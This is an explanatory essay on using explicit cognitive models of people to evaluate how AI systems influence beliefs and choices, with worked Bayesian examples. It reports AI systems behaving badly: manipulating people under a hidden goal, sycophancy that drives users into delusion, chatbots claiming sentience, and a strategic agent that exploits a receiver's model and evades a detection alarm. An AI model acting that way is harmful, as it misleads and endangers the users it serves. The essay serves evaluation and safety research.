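# Using explicit cognitive models of people to evaluate AI influence

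## What a cognitive model of a person is, and what it would do in an evaluation

An explicit cognitive model is a set of equations or a short program that represents what a person believes, what they want and how much they can compute, and uses these to predict what they will think or do next. Cognitive scientists write such models to explain ordinary behaviour, such as how an onlooker guesses where a stranger is heading, or why a first guess biases later estimates towards it. The model represents beliefs, goals, inference and choice separately, so a researcher can inspect each one and change it without changing the others. A neural network that maps situations directly to behaviour may predict just as well, but it has no labelled part that represents the person's beliefs.

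These models may now have a second use, in testing AI systems. AI influence is a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or choices caused by talking to an AI system. The companies that release these systems and the governments that oversee them want to know how large this influence is, and the usual way to measure it is to recruit people and have the AI talk to them. A cognitive model used in place of those people, called a stand-in, would cost little to run and could not be harmed. Its usefulness would depend on its predictive validity, which is how well its output forecasts what real people in a stated population do in a stated range of situations.

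### What trials measure, and where they stop

Any stand-in for human participants has to compete with some very good trials. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk about politics with one of 19 language models. The AI tried to persuade each participant of a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their average opinion afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to argue with facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

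Participants were randomly assigned to AIs, so the difference between groups is the effect of the conversation. But some questions can't be answered with this design, however large the budget.

Serious harm is the clearest example. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, to test whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people over public policy, money and health. They consider it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment, so they used harmless substitutes. The investment funds, food supplements and campaigning charities were fictional, and participants could lose only a small bonus. Such a study can show that an AI changes how people invest in a pretend portfolio, but not whether the same AI could persuade a frightened person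 to give up a pension.

Studying influence over long periods is also harder than it looks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites a six-week study of a wellness app. Researchers have used surveys to cover a whole year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those people chose the app themselves, so the survey cannot cleanly separate the app's effects from differences in who keeps using it. A year-long randomised trial would have a further problem, because the system's maker would have replaced it before the trial reported its results. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the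 August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive.

A stand-in for people would also be useful in training, where developers shape an AI's behaviour by scoring enormous numbers of its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. One of their methods generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn of the conversation and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Participants couldn't have chosen the reply themselves, because reading one candidate would have changed how they responded to the next. So the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict belief change, and used its predictions to choose the reply. That predictor is already a stand-in for a person, though an opaque one.

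The DeepMind studies are evidence against evaluating an AI's influence only by counting the manipulative tactics in its text. In one condition, the AI was instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had only a hidden goal, with no instruction to manipulate. In the public policy task, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained such a tactic, against 8.8% in the second, yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change of mind, though this correlation was not corrected for the number of correlations tried and deserves less weight than the comparison between conditions. Influence depends on the reader as well as the text, so an evaluation needs either a reader or something that behaves like one.

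A simulated user is any program that plays the user in a test or in training, whether an explicit cognitive model or a language model with a persona. Akbulut and colleagues also caution that the value of a test with simulated users depends on how realistic the simulation is. In their own data, the AI used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants, so a poor simulation can distort the AI's behaviour as well as misrepresent the person's.

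### The parts of an explicit model

An explicit model of someone under AI influence needs at least a prior, a likelihood, a utility and a choice rule. A small example with invented numbers shows how they work together. A woman is deciding between a steady fund and a risky one, much as participants did in DeepMind's finance task, and a chatbot has just argued for the risky one.

The prior is what she believes before she hears the chatbot's argument, for example that the risky fund has a 40% chance of doing well. The likelihood is how probable she thinks the evidence would be under each possibility. She might think the chatbot is three times as likely to make its argument if the fund will do well as if it won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies her odds by that ratio, so they go from 40:60 to 120:60 and her belief rises from 40% to 67%.

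The utility is how much each outcome is worth to her. Suppose the steady fund is worth 1 for certain, and the risky fund is worth 3 if it does well and 0 otherwise. Then the argument has raised the risky fund's expected value from 1.2 to 2.

The choice rule turns these values into behaviour. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta:

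P(choose a) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

For options worth 2 and 1, a person with beta = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with beta = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At beta = 0, she picks each option half the time. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding ten to both would not change the percentages.

At beta = 1, the chatbot raises her chance of choosing the risky fund from 55% to 73%, an influence of 18 percentage points. At beta = 3, the same argument, with the same effect on her beliefs, raises it from 65% to 95%, an influence of about 31 points. An evaluator who saw only her choices could not tell a large shift of belief in an erratic chooser from a smaller shift in a consistent one. The model is useful because it separates these two cases and lets the evaluator rerun the conversation with a more sceptical prior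 or higher stakes.

The model's explicit parts can also be wrong. Real people may not multiply odds, and may instead lean towards whatever they heard last. The model would then have a readable part for a process that does not happen. This kind of mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how the person really thinks or acts is called misspecification.

### From actions back to beliefs

The example runs forwards, from beliefs and values to a choice. People constantly run it backwards. They see someone act and infer what that person must have wanted and believed. Bayesian theory of mind is the account on which they do this by Bayesian inference over a model of how minds produce actions:

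P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The left side is the probability the onlooker assigns to each combination of belief and goal, given what the person did. The first term on the right is the probability that somebody with that belief and goal would act that way, which is calculated using a planning model with a choice rule. The last term is how probable the onlooker considered the combination before seeing the actions.

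*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch at food trucks. In one, the student can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking place. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, which never appears in the animation. The model reaches the same conclusion, because the detour is worth the walk only if he prefers the Mexican truck and thinks it might be round the corner. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the hidden space. Across scenarios, their average ratings correlated with the model's output at roughly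 0.9 for desires and a little under 0.8 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These numbers compare the model with onlookers' judgements. Nobody measured how hungry students walk. If onlookers share a wrong idea of how people behave, a model of onlookers will correlate strongly with their judgements and still fail to predict what the student does.

Earlier models in this family also assumed that the person being observed plans perfectly and occasionally slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents cases where this assumption leads to the wrong inference. In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door without collecting the others, and can no longer reach the gem. People watching see at once that it wants the red gem and has made a mistake.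 The Boltzmann model instead shifts its probability towards a yellow gem that needs no key, because a perfect planner who wanted the red gem would never have opened that door. In a second task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spells "paer", people infer that it meant "pear", but the Boltzmann model favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

Their alternative allows three kinds of mistake. The agent can briefly muddle its goal, as with the misspelling. It can plan only a few steps ahead, with a search budget that varies from one bout of planning to the next. It can also fumble an action it had planned correctly. The model's output correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzle (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling task (27 people), better overall than the Boltzmann model or versions with one kind of mistake removed. In the gem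 puzzle, though, simpler models did slightly better on trajectories that contained only fumbled actions.

The locked gem example matters more than the correlations for evaluating AI influence. If a user accepts a chatbot's bad plan and gets an outcome she never wanted, a model that doesn't allow for bad planning will conclude that she wanted it.

### Thinking as a cost

Why would anyone plan only a few steps ahead? One answer is that looking further isn't worth the trouble. Resource rationality is the assumption that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put it as a choice among mental strategies. Of all the strategies a brain can carry out, the best one maximises

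expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

where the cost is whatever the same time and attention could have earned elsewhere. A rule of thumb that is slightly wrong and very quick can beat a perfect calculation. The person never has to solve this optimisation consciously; on their account evolution, learning and development have mostly done so already.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) tested one of the idea's falsifiable predictions. Anchoring is the habit of starting from an initial number and adjusting too little. If people stop adjusting because their time is valuable, they should adjust less when penalized for time and more when penalized for errors. Participants predicted when a man would board his bus, using the timetable and examples of earlier delays. Depending on the round, they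 lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

The 24 people in the analysis behaved as if they started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the right answer. Charging for time cut this adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% of the distance, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. If a bus is 20 minutes late and the starting point stays at 7.5 minutes, charging for time lowers the typical guess from 13.8 minutes to 11.4. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the starting number, showed the same pattern.

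The equation suggests a specific hypothesis about AI. If a chatbot's first figure acts as the starting number, a hurried user should end up closer to it than a user with time to spare. This still needs to be tested in a trial, because the bus experiment didn't involve a chatbot and a hundred points were worth only one cent.

Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the idea as a method for building models. Under their procedure, when a prediction is wrong, the modeller revises the assumptions about which mental operations people use and how much time and effort these take, then tries again. This is reasonable in science, but it is a problem in an evaluation because almost any behaviour can look optimal in hindsight under some assumption about the time and effort thinking takes. Evaluators who use such a model as a stand-in for a person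 need to fix those assumptions before anyone sees how the AI affects people.

### Whose mind the model describes

Much the same mathematics turns up in work with quite different aims, and the papers are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary.

The example of the investor with two funds is a model of the person being influenced. It predicts what she will believe or choose after the conversation, which is what a trial would measure. An evaluation that replaces human participants with a model needs this kind of model.

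A cognitive model can also include what she thinks the chatbot is trying to do. Bayesian theory of mind applies here almost unchanged, with the AI in the place of the hungry student. Her view of the chatbot's intentions can change the forecast a great deal. When she took the argument at face value, her chance of choosing the risky fund rose from 55% to 73% at beta = 1. Suppose instead that she gives even odds to the chatbot being a hired advocate, which would produce a favourable argument whether the fund is good or bad. Suppose also that an honest chatbot would produce one 60% of the time if the fund is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. The argument is now only a third more likely under a good fund than under a bad one (80% against 60%). Her belief that the fund is good rises from 40% to 47%, and her chance of choosing it rises from 55% to only 60%. Her suspicion that the chatbot is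 an advocate rises from 50% to 74%. In the DeepMind finance studies, the AI did have a hidden goal, while participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. A stand-in with the wrong level of suspicion would mispredict the AI's influence on those participants, even if it matched them in every other way.

A cognitive model can also be fitted to the AI's own outputs. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. A friend, for example, has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it was. The speaker picks one of eight phrases, and the model explains the choice as a weighted sum of three utilities: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. One parameter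 describes the appearance the speaker aims for, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). Its value for human speakers was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind. The gap was much larger for language models given the same two instructions. Language models told to make someone feel good also gave great weight to seeming kind, and little to informing the listener or actually pleasing her. Murthy and colleagues propose this pattern as a signature of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or validate what the user says regardless of its truth. The proposal still needs to be checked on models trained to be sycophantic, and the method depends on a fixed menu of phrases. The method looks useful for evaluating an AI's tone and candour, but it doesn't measure what the listener ends up believing, so it cannot replace participants in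 a trial of influence.

### Four tests of predictive validity

"The model predicts people well" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Four tests, ordered from easiest to hardest, distinguish them.

The easiest test is to predict how new people will respond in a familiar situation. Researchers fit the model to one group and forecast how others from the same population will respond to the same task. Many published correlations don't establish even this much. Alanqary and colleagues chose their model's constants to maximise its agreement with a set of human judgements, then reported its agreement with those same judgements. They also found that most other settings of the constants gave high correlations, which helps, but this doesn't test whether the model can predict the judgements of new people. Researchers also need to be careful about what counts as the same population.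 In the DeepMind studies, 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money on health and public policy, although their beliefs had strengthened less. A model with a single parameter for persuadability could not reproduce that pattern, but one with separate parts for belief and choice could at least represent it.

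The model also has to work in new situations. If it was fitted to conversations about investments, it has to forecast conversations about health with no refitting. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain did not predict results in the others well. The AI was most effective on finance and least on health. In the health task, the AI without instructions to manipulate was worse at strengthening people's beliefs than a set of static cards, possibly because the cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually convincing. A stand-in would have to predict that result. The gem and spelling tasks show the same problem on a smaller scale. The best beta for the Boltzmann model was 0.125 in one and 2.0 in the other, a sixteenfold difference. The richer model kept its structure across the two tasks but needed different constants, and its search noise changed by a factor of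 25.

A harder test uses situations that an AI has altered. Models of people are built on data from a world where other people did most of the persuading. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to argue with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other instructions. Data on human canvassers would give us little idea of how much the twenty-fifth claim moves someone. The person may change as well as the conversation. *Living with AI Companions* raises the possibility that people who first approach a chatbot as a tool come to treat it as company. If so, their utility function has changed, and a model that fixes it at the outset will miss the influence it was meant to detect.

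The last test uses situations that an AI has searched out *because of* the model. Optimising against a model means looking for the AI behaviour that scores best according to a model of people, whether the aim is to harm, please or protect them. The search favours replies the model overrates as much as replies that work. Suppose the true effects of candidate replies and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. For the best-scoring of 12 candidates, the model predicts an average gain of 2.3 points over a typical reply, but the real gain averages 1.15. For the best of 10,000, the predicted gain is about 5.4 points and the real gain about 2.7. The model is as accurate as before on a typical reply, but the search has selected replies it overrates.

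Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence here. They used a trained predictor to choose among 12 or 20 candidate replies, then measured the effect on people. For openly available models, the selected replies were 2.32 points more persuasive than unselected ones. For commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points, and there was no gain in one of the two studies. So a model of people can still identify more persuasive replies when it is used to select among a modest number of candidates. But this predictor was a neural network trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and choosing among a dozen or so candidates is a much smaller search than a full training run. Selection also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points among the openly available models, an effect that the predictor's score did not measure.

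## A simulated Bayesian user and a chatbot that agrees with everything

The least demanding use of a cognitive model is to explain an effect that people have already noticed. During 2025, journalists and lawyers described people who had developed delusions through conversations with chatbots, and many blamed sycophancy. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues used a simulation to test whether careful reasoning would protect a user from this. They paired a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule exactly with a simulated chatbot that often agrees with whatever she has just said, and she still sometimes became certain of a falsehood. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), which presents a later mathematical model of the same problem, credits them with the first formal framework for it.

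### One round of conversation

The simulated user is unsure about one yes-or-no question. In the running example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulated world they are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. She voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" in proportion to her current belief in each. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
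2. The world produces two facts, which work like the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline favours safety with probability 3/5. If they were dangerous, it would do so with probability 2/5.
3. The bot replies with a headline. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it picks the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
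4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how the bot picks its replies.

The bot supports whichever view she has just expressed, even if she switches from "safe" to "dangerous" a moment later. It has no goal of persuading her either way.

Chandra and colleagues simulated two versions of the bot and two of the user. The hallucinating bot can invent a headline when neither of the real ones suits the user. The factual bot has to report one of the two real headlines, but it can pick the more flattering one. The naive user takes every reply for a true headline picked at random. The informed user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and works out the bot's sycophancy and the safety of vaccines together.

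Each simulated user started undecided. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, in steps of 0.1, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They chose arbitrary settings that seemed plausible, and report that the overall pattern doesn't depend on them.

| User | Bot | Rate of catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
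| Naive | Hallucinating | Above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | Lower than with the hallucinating bot, but still above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Hallucinating | Above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then falling from about 0.6 |
| Informed | Factual | Above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.2, and rising with π |

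With the hallucinating bot, the risk to informed users falls at high π because the bot agrees so consistently, inventing headlines when necessary, that users recognize what it is doing. They stop trusting it, and their belief stays near 50%. The risk is much larger for naive users, whose results need an axis that runs past 60%, while every result for informed users fits on one that ends at about 1.5%.

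### Twelve headlines

The model is simple enough to check by hand. Each headline multiplies the naive user's odds for the side it supports by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. If an undecided user sees eleven more headlines for the falsehood than for the truth, her odds for the falsehood reach 86 to 1. With twelve more, they reach 130 to 1, which puts her past 99%.

With an impartial bot, each reply favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4. The user's belief moves in both directions but drifts towards the truth on average. The chance that it ever gets twelve steps closer to the falsehood than where it started is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)^12, or about 0.8%. The chance that this happens within 100 rounds is about 0.7%.

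So even a perfectly honest source deludes a few users through bad luck. The paper's warning about scale borrows a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. By the same multiplication, the model's honest bot would delude about seven million. Only the excess over that baseline can be attributed to sycophancy, and the absolute rates are not forecasts.

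Sycophancy matters because the direction of the next step now depends on what she already believes. Let b be her belief in the falsehood. With the hallucinating bot, the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × b

At π = 0.5, this passes one half when b passes 60%. Above that point, the typical reply moves her further from the truth, so she becomes more likely to voice the falsehood and receive more support for it. If the conversation can go on indefinitely, an undecided user has about a 31% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also ran a comparison bot that invents headlines at random, whatever she says. At the same rate of invention, that bot would make her 99% sure of the falsehood only about 9% of the time, so most of the damage comes from the feedback rather than from the inventions.

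The factual bot is more interesting, because it never states a falsehood. When she says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true headline that supports her unless both headlines favour safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It therefore supports her in 64% of those rounds. When she says vaccines are safe, it contradicts her only if both headlines point to danger, which happens 16% of the time. At π = 1, the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

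0.16 + 0.48 × b

In the first round, when the user is undecided, this chance is exactly 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. But it passes one half once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, and seeing three more headlines for the falsehood than against it is enough to make her that sure. After that, the true headlines the bot picks tend to strengthen her false belief, which makes the bot more likely to pick others like them. About 15% of users who start undecided would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood. This supports one of the paper's main conclusions, that a chatbot which never makes things up can still mislead people by choosing what to mention.

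The self-feeding zone exists only when the bot's sycophancy, π, exceeds about 0.42 for the factual bot or about 0.17 for the hallucinating bot. Below those values, the next reply is more likely to support the truth than the falsehood, no matter how strongly the user believes the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that real chatbots fall between 50% and 70% on this scale, an order-of-magnitude estimate based on a benchmark called SycEval. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites a much lower figure from SycEval. On mathematical and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to match the user's mistaken belief 14.66% of the time. For an undecided naive user and a hallucinating bot, the higher range implies a risk of roughly 31% to 40%, and the lower figure about 6%. Neither is a clean measurement of π. In the model, π includes agreeing with users who happen to be right, which the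 lower figure leaves out. Results on questions with known answers are also weak evidence of how a chatbot handles someone's new theory of consciousness.

### What the naive user gets wrong

Chandra and colleagues argue that we shouldn't see spirals as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, since ideal reasoners have them too. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an explainer from the United Nations University, summarizes this as "even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". The naive user is perfectly rational only in the narrow sense that she applies Bayes' rule without error. She applies it using a misspecified model of the bot, meaning one that describes the bot falsely.

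A short derivation shows how much of the risk comes from that one mistake. Let R be the ratio

R = P(replies so far | falsehood) ÷ P(replies so far | truth)

where both probabilities come from the user's own model of the bot. If she started undecided, R is simply her odds on the falsehood. Now suppose that vaccines are safe and her model of the bot is correct. Then R is as likely to shrink as to grow in a precise sense: its expected value after the next reply equals its value now. With an impartial bot, for instance, R shrinks to two thirds with probability 0.6 and grows by half with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.

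Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies to any quantity that, like R, starts at 1, can't go below zero and has no tendency to rise or fall on average. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. Being 99% sure of the falsehood means R has reached 99, so a user who starts undecided and models the bot correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of becoming that sure, however long she talks. The impartial bot's (2/3)^12 is just under this limit because the twelfth headline takes R past 99 to 130.

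For the informed user, the limit applies to her average risk over her prior on π. Her risk with one bot can be above 1 in 99 if her risk with others is below it. This fits the paper's results, in which her rates vary with π but never exceed 1.5%. An informed user who says she is 99% sure is wrong about 1% of the time.

The naive user's 50% at π = 1 is about fifty times the limit. The limit doesn't hold for her, even though she uses Bayes' rule, because R is no longer a fair game. Each time she states the falsehood to a fully sycophantic hallucinating bot, R is certain to grow by half.

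A user can also fall between the two. Suppose she thinks sycophantic bots exist but assigns only a 2% probability to the kind she is talking to. Her risk with that kind of bot is then at most 1 ÷ (99 × 0.02), or about 50%. If she assigns that kind zero probability, there is no limit, and she is the naive user.

This changes how we should read the paper's advice that awareness campaigns would help but not solve the problem. In the model, understanding the bot removes nearly all of the danger, but the informed user knows the exact rule by which a sycophantic bot picks each reply and lacks only the value of π. A small-print notice that chatbots can be agreeable would not give a real person that knowledge, and we can't infer from the simulation what a vaguer warning would achieve.

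### Can people do better than the ideal user?

The paper wrongly treats the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on human robustness, inferring that if she can spiral, real people must be more vulnerable. Bayes' rule gives her the most accurate beliefs on average, given her assumptions, but it doesn't minimise the chance of one particular mistake. For example, someone who never changes her mind learns nothing, but she also can't be talked into anything.

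Most real people also already have an opinion about vaccines. The hallucinating bot at π = 0.5 deludes about 31% of undecided naive users, but the risk is under half a percent for a naive user who starts with a 12% belief in the falsehood and 64% for one who starts with a 69% belief. Chandra and colleagues mention that a stronger prior for the truth lowers the rates without changing the pattern, but the size of the change matters to an evaluator. The same chatbot is nearly harmless to one user and dangerous to another, and a test that starts every simulated user at 50% will miss this.

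Updating slowly protects a user less from a sycophantic bot than from an impartial one. A user who lets each headline multiply her odds by only 1.2 needs 26 net headlines instead of 12, so an impartial bot would delude her in only about one in 38,000 conversations. But with the half-sycophantic bot, the risk falls only from 31% to 24%, because its replies still track her opinion, however slowly it changes.

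Outside sources reduce her risk more. If half of what she hears about vaccines comes from sources that don't adapt to her, and she gives it the same weight, the effect is the same as cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25, and her risk falls to about 13%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) uses a model that adds a user's taste for flattery. In that model she has two stable states, one of them delusional, and strong enough genuine evidence from outside can move her out of the delusional one. *Teacher Knows It Best* models users who talk to one another as well as to their chatbots, and calculates how long an evidence-based intervention takes to pull average opinion out of a delusion. Both results are theoretical, so they show that recovery is possible under certain assumptions, but not that these interventions work on people.

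A real user could also leave the conversation, but the simulated user stays for all 100 rounds whatever happens. A simulated user who starts at 50% needs at least twelve replies to reach 99% confidence, and a real user could leave before then.

There is also some evidence that people trust AI less than an ideal reasoner would. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), participants judged the credibility of news stories, in some conditions with an AI's prediction. Fully calibrated Bayesian users, who knew how accurate they and the AI were, would have adopted the AI's verdict on every story. The participants followed it only partly, which makes people less accurate when the AI is right but helps them avoid its mistakes.

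People can also do much worse than the simulated user, because they can be lonely, enjoy praise, and forget headlines that contradict their beliefs. The ideal user is a useful reference point, but real users can do better or worse.

### A bot that reasons one step further

The informed user's safety depends on the simulation having no bot that tailors its replies to informed users. The impartial bot takes no account of the user, and the naive user assumes she is talking to that bot. The sycophantic bot picks the replies that would most convince a naive user, and the informed user knows this and corrects for it. If a bot picked the replies that would most convince an informed user, she would be wrong about how it behaves, just as the naive user is wrong about the sycophantic bot, and the limit of 1 in 99 would no longer hold.

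In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study this kind of mismatch in general. They start from a known limit of such hierarchies, which is that someone who reasons about others to a fixed depth can't correctly represent a person who reasons more deeply, because the deeper reasoner's mind contains a model of the first person's mind. The deeper reasoner can exploit this.

The main example is a 12-round bargaining game between simulated players. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers three kinds of sender: one who makes offers at random, and two who bargain, with different limits on what they will give up. Refusing a low offer from a bargainer makes sense because it can bring a better one, but the best policy with a random sender is to accept every offer, since refusing doesn't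 improve later offers.

A sender who can simulate this reasoning opens with a generous offer. A bargainer would hardly ever do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts them sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. The receiver reasoned correctly but, like the naive user, she lost because the true explanation wasn't among those she considered.

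Alon and colleagues propose an alarm that lets the receiver notice something is off without understanding the trick. One check compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences from each kind of sender she knows about. Offers that are too regular compress too well. The other check compares her total winnings with what each kind of sender should have given her. If no known sender passes both, she refuses every further offer, which hurts both players, so a sender who knows about the alarm has a reason to behave better. In one configuration, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

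It also goes off too easily. With strict settings, it almost always ended up flagging senders who were in fact random. Even with lenient settings, the receiver's average winnings from an honest random sender fell from about 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. A sender who knows how the checks work can also vary its offers just enough to pass them for a while.

Alon and colleagues suggest applying a similar check to the output of language models. In the vaccine example, this would easily catch a fully sycophantic bot that hallucinates, but not one that sticks to facts. A naive user who is convinced of the falsehood expects an honest bot to support her about 60% of the time. The hallucinating bot supports her every time, and under her assumptions the chance of an honest bot giving twelve supportive replies in a row is only 0.6^12, or about 0.2%. She could notice that without ever having heard of sycophancy.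 But the factual bot supports her 64% of the time, and she would need more than a thousand replies to reliably tell 64% from 60%. This fits one of the stranger results in the simulation, that the factual bot did more damage to informed users than the hallucinating one. Chandra and colleagues guess that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, which is consistent with this calculation.

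Thinking harder about the other side's motives also gives only partial protection. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* summarises earlier simulations in which agents who reasoned deeply about others were harder to fool, but also saw intentions behind random or harmless behaviour, much as a paranoid person does. An awareness campaign could make people more prone to this error. The informed user already has a mild version of the problem, since she learns almost nothing from a bot once she decides it is very sycophantic.

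### Real spirals

The simulation shows that agreement alone *could* produce delusions, but not whether it does so in real cases. Researchers can now compare it with transcripts of such cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. They checked 560 of the model's judgements by hand and found that these agreed moderately with their own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

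The logs fit the model's central assumption well. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the user's theory. About half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, which evidence could at least support or undermine.

But the model cannot represent most of the sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The simulated bot passes on headlines and never praises anyone. Praise would not affect the simulated user anyway, because she has beliefs but no utility, so nothing can be pleasant or painful for her to believe.

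The chatbot itself is also a large part of what these people came to believe in. All 19 users treated it as sentient, and it implied that it was in 21.2% of its messages. In the simulation, the bot only passes on information about something else, and the more it flatters the informed user, the less she thinks of it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) makes a related conceptual argument. It accepts that sycophancy deserves attention, but describes people who come to find mainstream knowledge irrelevant compared with the private understanding they have built with a chatbot. These people have changed what they count as evidence, which the simulation holds fixed.

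Attachment seems to affect how long people stay. After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, though this is a correlation, and attached users may simply talk more. Length matters a great deal in the model, because the simulated user needs at least twelve replies to reach 99% confidence. The median conversation in the logs was too short for that, with 14 messages, or about seven replies. Some very long conversations raised the average to about 82 messages. Each person had about 250 conversations, so if beliefs carry over from one to the next, people received more than enough replies. A better model would have the user decide after each round whether to continue.

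In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested the feedback loop more directly, using 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. The participants were recruited largely through a support group for chatbot users. The researchers labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier messages from each side predicted later ones. Their statistical model fitted the data far worse when it assumed that chatbots echo users but never influence them. This favours a two-way loop like the one in the simulation over the view that chatbots merely repeat what deluded people tell them.

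In the logs, however, the chatbot's influence on the user's later messages halved in less than one turn, whereas a Bayesian user gives a reply from round one the same weight in round 100. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the next chatbot message would endorse a delusion. The simulated bot has no such persistence, because each of its replies depends only on what the user has just said. If a user voiced a moment's doubt, the simulated bot would support the doubt, whereas the chatbot in the logs would often have carried on with the delusion. Mehta and colleagues measured what people wrote, which can change faster than what they believe, so the short half-life doesn't prove that the beliefs faded.

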